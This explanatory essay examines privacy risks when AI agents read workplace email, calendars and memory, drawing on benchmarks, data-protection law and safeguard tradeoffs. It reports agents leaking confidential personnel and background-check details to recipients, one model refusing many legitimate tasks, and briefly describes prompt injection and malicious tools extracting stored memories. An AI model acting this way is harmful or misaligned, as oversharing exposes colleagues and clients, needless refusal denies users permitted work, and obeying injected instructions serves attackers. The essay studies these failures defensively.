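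| Agent | Shared everything required | Disclosed a forbidden item | Refused | Disclosed a forbidden item when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Gemini was the best at including what the recipient needed and the worst at leaving out the rest. Opus usually managed both. The researchers used a search procedure to find everyday requests that led other models to disclose too much, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. They advise reading the rates as a ranking of agents.

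In the main test, agents received the contents of the applications as text and wrote only the final message. Goel and Gurevych also had two Claude models operate the applications directly. Many runs ended before the agent had produced anything. Among the runs that did produce something, Opus disclosed too much in six of 14 and Sonnet in eight of ten. In one run, Nora wanted a status update, and the user asked Opus to check a to-do list and send her a quick message with the remaining items. Opus sent all 12, including errands involving a plumber and a vet. It arguably followed the request literally, but most people would expect it to leave the errands out. Sonnet made a more serious mistake when it put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a peer.

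Newer agents have the same problem. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications. Claude Opus 5 disclosed protected information in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4%, the highest. In one task, someone in human resources asked for an update on a job candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, found the candidate's background check and sent details from it to the hiring manager, who didn't need them.

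These rates are also high by design, because a language model rewrote the instructions to make disclosure more likely. The rewritten instructions might call for a self-contained briefing, for example, but none called for the protected information. Real managers ask for such briefings too, but less often. The same model's rate could also differ by more than 10 points depending on the software framework around it.

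Agents were best at protecting information that looks sensitive. They disclosed credit-card information in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Preferences and bookings are what an agent gathers when it tries to learn what its user wants. Calendars had the highest average disclosure rate of any source.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 125 workplace cases. In one, a data scientist, Alice, asks an agent to email her department head requesting money for more computing power. The agent should include the usage statistics it finds in the records and leave out the evidence that Alice plays video games when the machines fail. Depending on the model, agents disclosed something sensitive in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which disclosed sensitive information least often, also left out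 almost half of the information the recipients needed.

Models were generally more careful with people outside the company than inside it, which is reassuring for the client deck. But when writing to outsiders, Grok-3 disclosed 45% of the sensitive material in internal drafts, compared with 21% of sensitive material overall. Fu and colleagues also mention the risk of revealing a negotiator's walk-away price, and the pricing slides might reveal something similar at renewal.

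More context made both problems worse. With 12 necessary and 12 sensitive items instead of one of each, GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive more often and passed on a smaller share of what the recipient needed. It also disclosed sensitive information nearly twice as often when users listed relevant sources to help it. A manager who writes "everything you need is in the project channel" could easily have this effect.

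Occasional disclosures add up over many tasks. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the stored memories of ten invented people, with about 147 facts each, and asked them to write to recipients such as landlords, employers and loan officers. A fact could be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another. The researchers measured the share of facts that a model ever disclosed to someone who shouldn't have had them. For GPT-5, this share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, it reached 25.1%, because the model disclosed different facts each time. Across eight models, the share with five attempts ranged from 14.8% to 69.1%.

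A small chance of disclosure is enough to produce this pattern. If a fact has probability p of slipping into any one message, and messages are independent, the probability that it has slipped out at least once after n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message independently has a 0.5% chance of disclosing private information, the chance of at least one disclosure in 200 messages is about 63%. An agent that seems safe in a week's trial may therefore disclose a good deal over a year.

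The models tested in *CIMemories* usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also disclosed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Other mistakes were stranger, such as telling an emergency room about a withheld bonus. These older models worked without tools. GPT-5 also labeled which disclosures were inappropriate, although the researchers kept only cases where it gave the same answer for three personas with different attitudes to privacy. Hannoon and colleagues did not use *CIMemories* in their main experiments because many of the memories make sense only together, and they note that much of the released data lacks labels.

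Users are unlikely to notice such disclosures, because the task usually succeeds. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that most leaks occur on steps where the agent does its job but shares more than the recipients are authorised to know. Training may contribute to this, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start volunteering details from memory, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

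### A larger target for attackers

An email, web page or shared document can contain instructions meant for an agent, and an agent that mistakes them for its user's could send information to an attacker. Broad access increases the potential damage. An agent that can read only the project folder can't leak the rest of the mailbox, even if an attacker misleads it. The tools an agent calls are another risk. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, found that keeping each user's memory separate doesn't stop a malicious third-party tool from extracting it.

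Commercial assistants have some of these weaknesses. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika through about 3,800 conversations with invented users. In a proof of concept with Gemini, stored information reached an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

Memory can also collect sensitive facts without an attacker. Users often paste documents for a single task, and the text may happen to contain a word such as "remember". In the audit, such wording made Copilot store 25% more sensitive information, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. A pasted email from a colleague could have the same effect.

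### What data protection and employment law require

In the European Union, an employer that lets agents read staff email has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. The law protects colleagues and clients as well as the person using the agent. Of its principles, the two that matter most here are purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them, and data minimisation, which requires it to limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes.

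Reading recent emails to a client so as to send that client a deck fits both principles fairly easily. Reading five years of everyone's messages in case they reveal what the manager likes is much harder to justify. "Helping with whatever comes up" is hardly a specified purpose, and without a purpose nobody can say which data are necessary. The law is stricter here than contextual integrity, since Nissenbaum doesn't object to large flows of information if they are appropriate.

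An employer also needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is rarely a good basis at work because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The manager also can't consent for a client. Employers often rely on their legitimate interests instead, which they must weigh against the interests of the people whose data they use.

EU law gives extra protection to data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other matters. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection can extend to data that reveal such facts indirectly, such as a spouse's name. An employer therefore can't assume that calendar entries are harmless if its agent draws conclusions from them.

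Human rights law also limits how employers may monitor staff. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), an employer read an employee's messages on an account he had opened for work. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told courts to consider whether the employer gave notice, how much it read, whether it had a legitimate reason and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

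Rules on workplace monitoring vary by country and state. German works councils have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which probably includes many agents that read messages. US federal law gives employers wide freedom to monitor their own systems, but New York requires them to notify staff in writing, and California gives employees some rights over their data.

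The memory and logs of an agent that sends slide decks may show who answers slowly or who complains about whom, even though the agent isn't there to monitor anyone. An employer that consulted these records in a disciplinary case would be using them for a new purpose and would have to justify that use separately.

Regulators have only begun to address agents directly. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. An agent that infers from emails that a colleague is unhappy therefore falls outside the ban, although the GDPR still applies. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations are responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The risks it listed include setting overly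 broad purposes for processing data and letting agents process more information than a task needs.

### What safeguards cost in accuracy

Per-task access limits the agent to the records a task requires. It fits the law well and may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Ning and colleagues' phone tests, a model inferred preferences about as well from the 50 most relevant events in a user's history as from the full log, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that having less to sort through can make an agent both more discreet and more complete. Choosing the right records is difficult. A search system has to read the full log to pick the best 50 events, although a company can run that search itself and give the model only the results. A fixed limit, such as "this client's folder", exposes less but would miss a relevant message in another channel.

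Processing records on the user's own device keeps them from the company that runs the model. This usually requires a smaller model, which may be worse at inference, as the smaller model was in Xiang and colleagues' tests of outdated preferences. But training can make small models more discreet. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained one that kept its rate on the *CIMemories* test below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. Developers can also split the work between the device and the cloud, as *MemPrivacy* (2026) proposes for memory shared between the two. Its test uses 200 invented users to measure how much such protection reduces usefulness. None of these measures protects a colleague whose messages the manager's device processes.

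Keeping an agent's data for only a short time limits what an attacker or a curious employer can find later, and it clears out some of the old preferences that mislead agents. But it also removes evidence the agent could learn from. If a client gets a deck every quarter, an agent that forgets everything after 90 days will have at most one or two examples. It would also forget instructions like "never show this client internal prices". A better rule might keep explicit instructions longer than the agent's inferences, since the user chose to give them.

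Editable memory should improve accuracy, because users can correct wrong entries. It protects privacy only if users can see everything stored and delete it completely. Jarin and colleagues found that users could see about 20% less memory than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced later disclosures, but all five assistants still disclosed some information, including facts about health and self-harm.

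Developers can also try to control what the agent sends. The table shows how four such changes affected privacy and usefulness. In the last column, Goel and Gurevych report the share of scenarios in which the agent included everything required, while Fu and colleagues report the share of necessary items it included.

| Change | Cases with an inappropriate disclosure | Necessary information included |
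|---|---|---|
| Instruct the agent to consider the task or recipient (Goel and Gurevych, three versions) | 37.7% → 12.5–15.4% | 63.2% → 78.9–86.3% |
| Have another model redact the message (Goel and Gurevych) | 37.7% → 10.2% | 63.3% → 22.5% |
| Tell the agent to withhold sensitive information (Fu and colleagues) | 27.8% → 21.3% | 93.0% → 81.0% |
| Have the agent reason about the sender's and recipient's roles (Fu and colleagues) | 27.8% → 22.1% | 93.0% → 84.9% |

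The redacting model removed too much because it had no information about the task. The studies disagree about whether instructions make an agent less useful. Goel and Gurevych's averages include GPT-5.4, which had refused 42% of the scenarios, so the instructions may have helped partly by getting it to proceed. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-5, which already shared 93% of the necessary information and had little room to improve. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found that cautious instructions made GPT-5 share less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Instructions take little effort and are worth using, but they don't replace limits on access.

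### Whether a question collects less

If the agent asks whether the client should see slides 12 to 14, it learns one fact from the person entitled to decide, for a purpose they both understand. To infer the answer, it might read hundreds of messages from people who don't know it exists. This is probably the best privacy argument for asking.

Asking has less of a privacy advantage if the agent has to read widely before it knows it needs to ask. The answer may also contain more than the agent asked for. The manager might reply that the client mustn't see the prices because it is close to bankruptcy, which the agent then has to keep confidential. Some questions are more intrusive than looking something up. An agent ordering lunch could check what the manager usually has, whereas asking about dietary needs might lead the manager to mention a medical condition.

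Supporters of broad access reply that employers and human assistants already see the records an agent would see. An executive's assistant may read all of the executive's mail, and the people who write to the executive usually know this. In that case, existing norms already allow much of this sharing, and replacing the assistant with an agent could even improve privacy. A colleague who mentions a hospital appointment in an email may prefer to have it read by software that deletes it after the task than by a person she meets at lunch.

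Most managers don't have an assistant who reads all their email, so the people who write to them don't expect one. A human assistant also forgets most messages, while an agent can keep notes on all of them. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, makes a similar point about AI companies that describe memory as "being known". A friend who knows someone also forgets, misremembers and checks in, but a log of memories does none of this. A human assistant also usually works for the same employer as the people whose messages they read, while a separate company may run the agent's model.

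The comparison with employers is weaker still. Under the Bărbulescu judgment, an employer's technical ability to open a mailbox doesn't entitle it to read everything. Opening one mailbox to investigate a complaint is also very different from having software read every mailbox every day.

The reply works best when an agent takes over a task that someone already does with the same records. For the deck, those records are the project folder and the manager's recent emails to the client, which the manager could reasonably open for this purpose. If they don't show whether the prices should go out, asking the manager takes a few seconds, while a wider search would involve dozens of people who have nothing to do with the deck.
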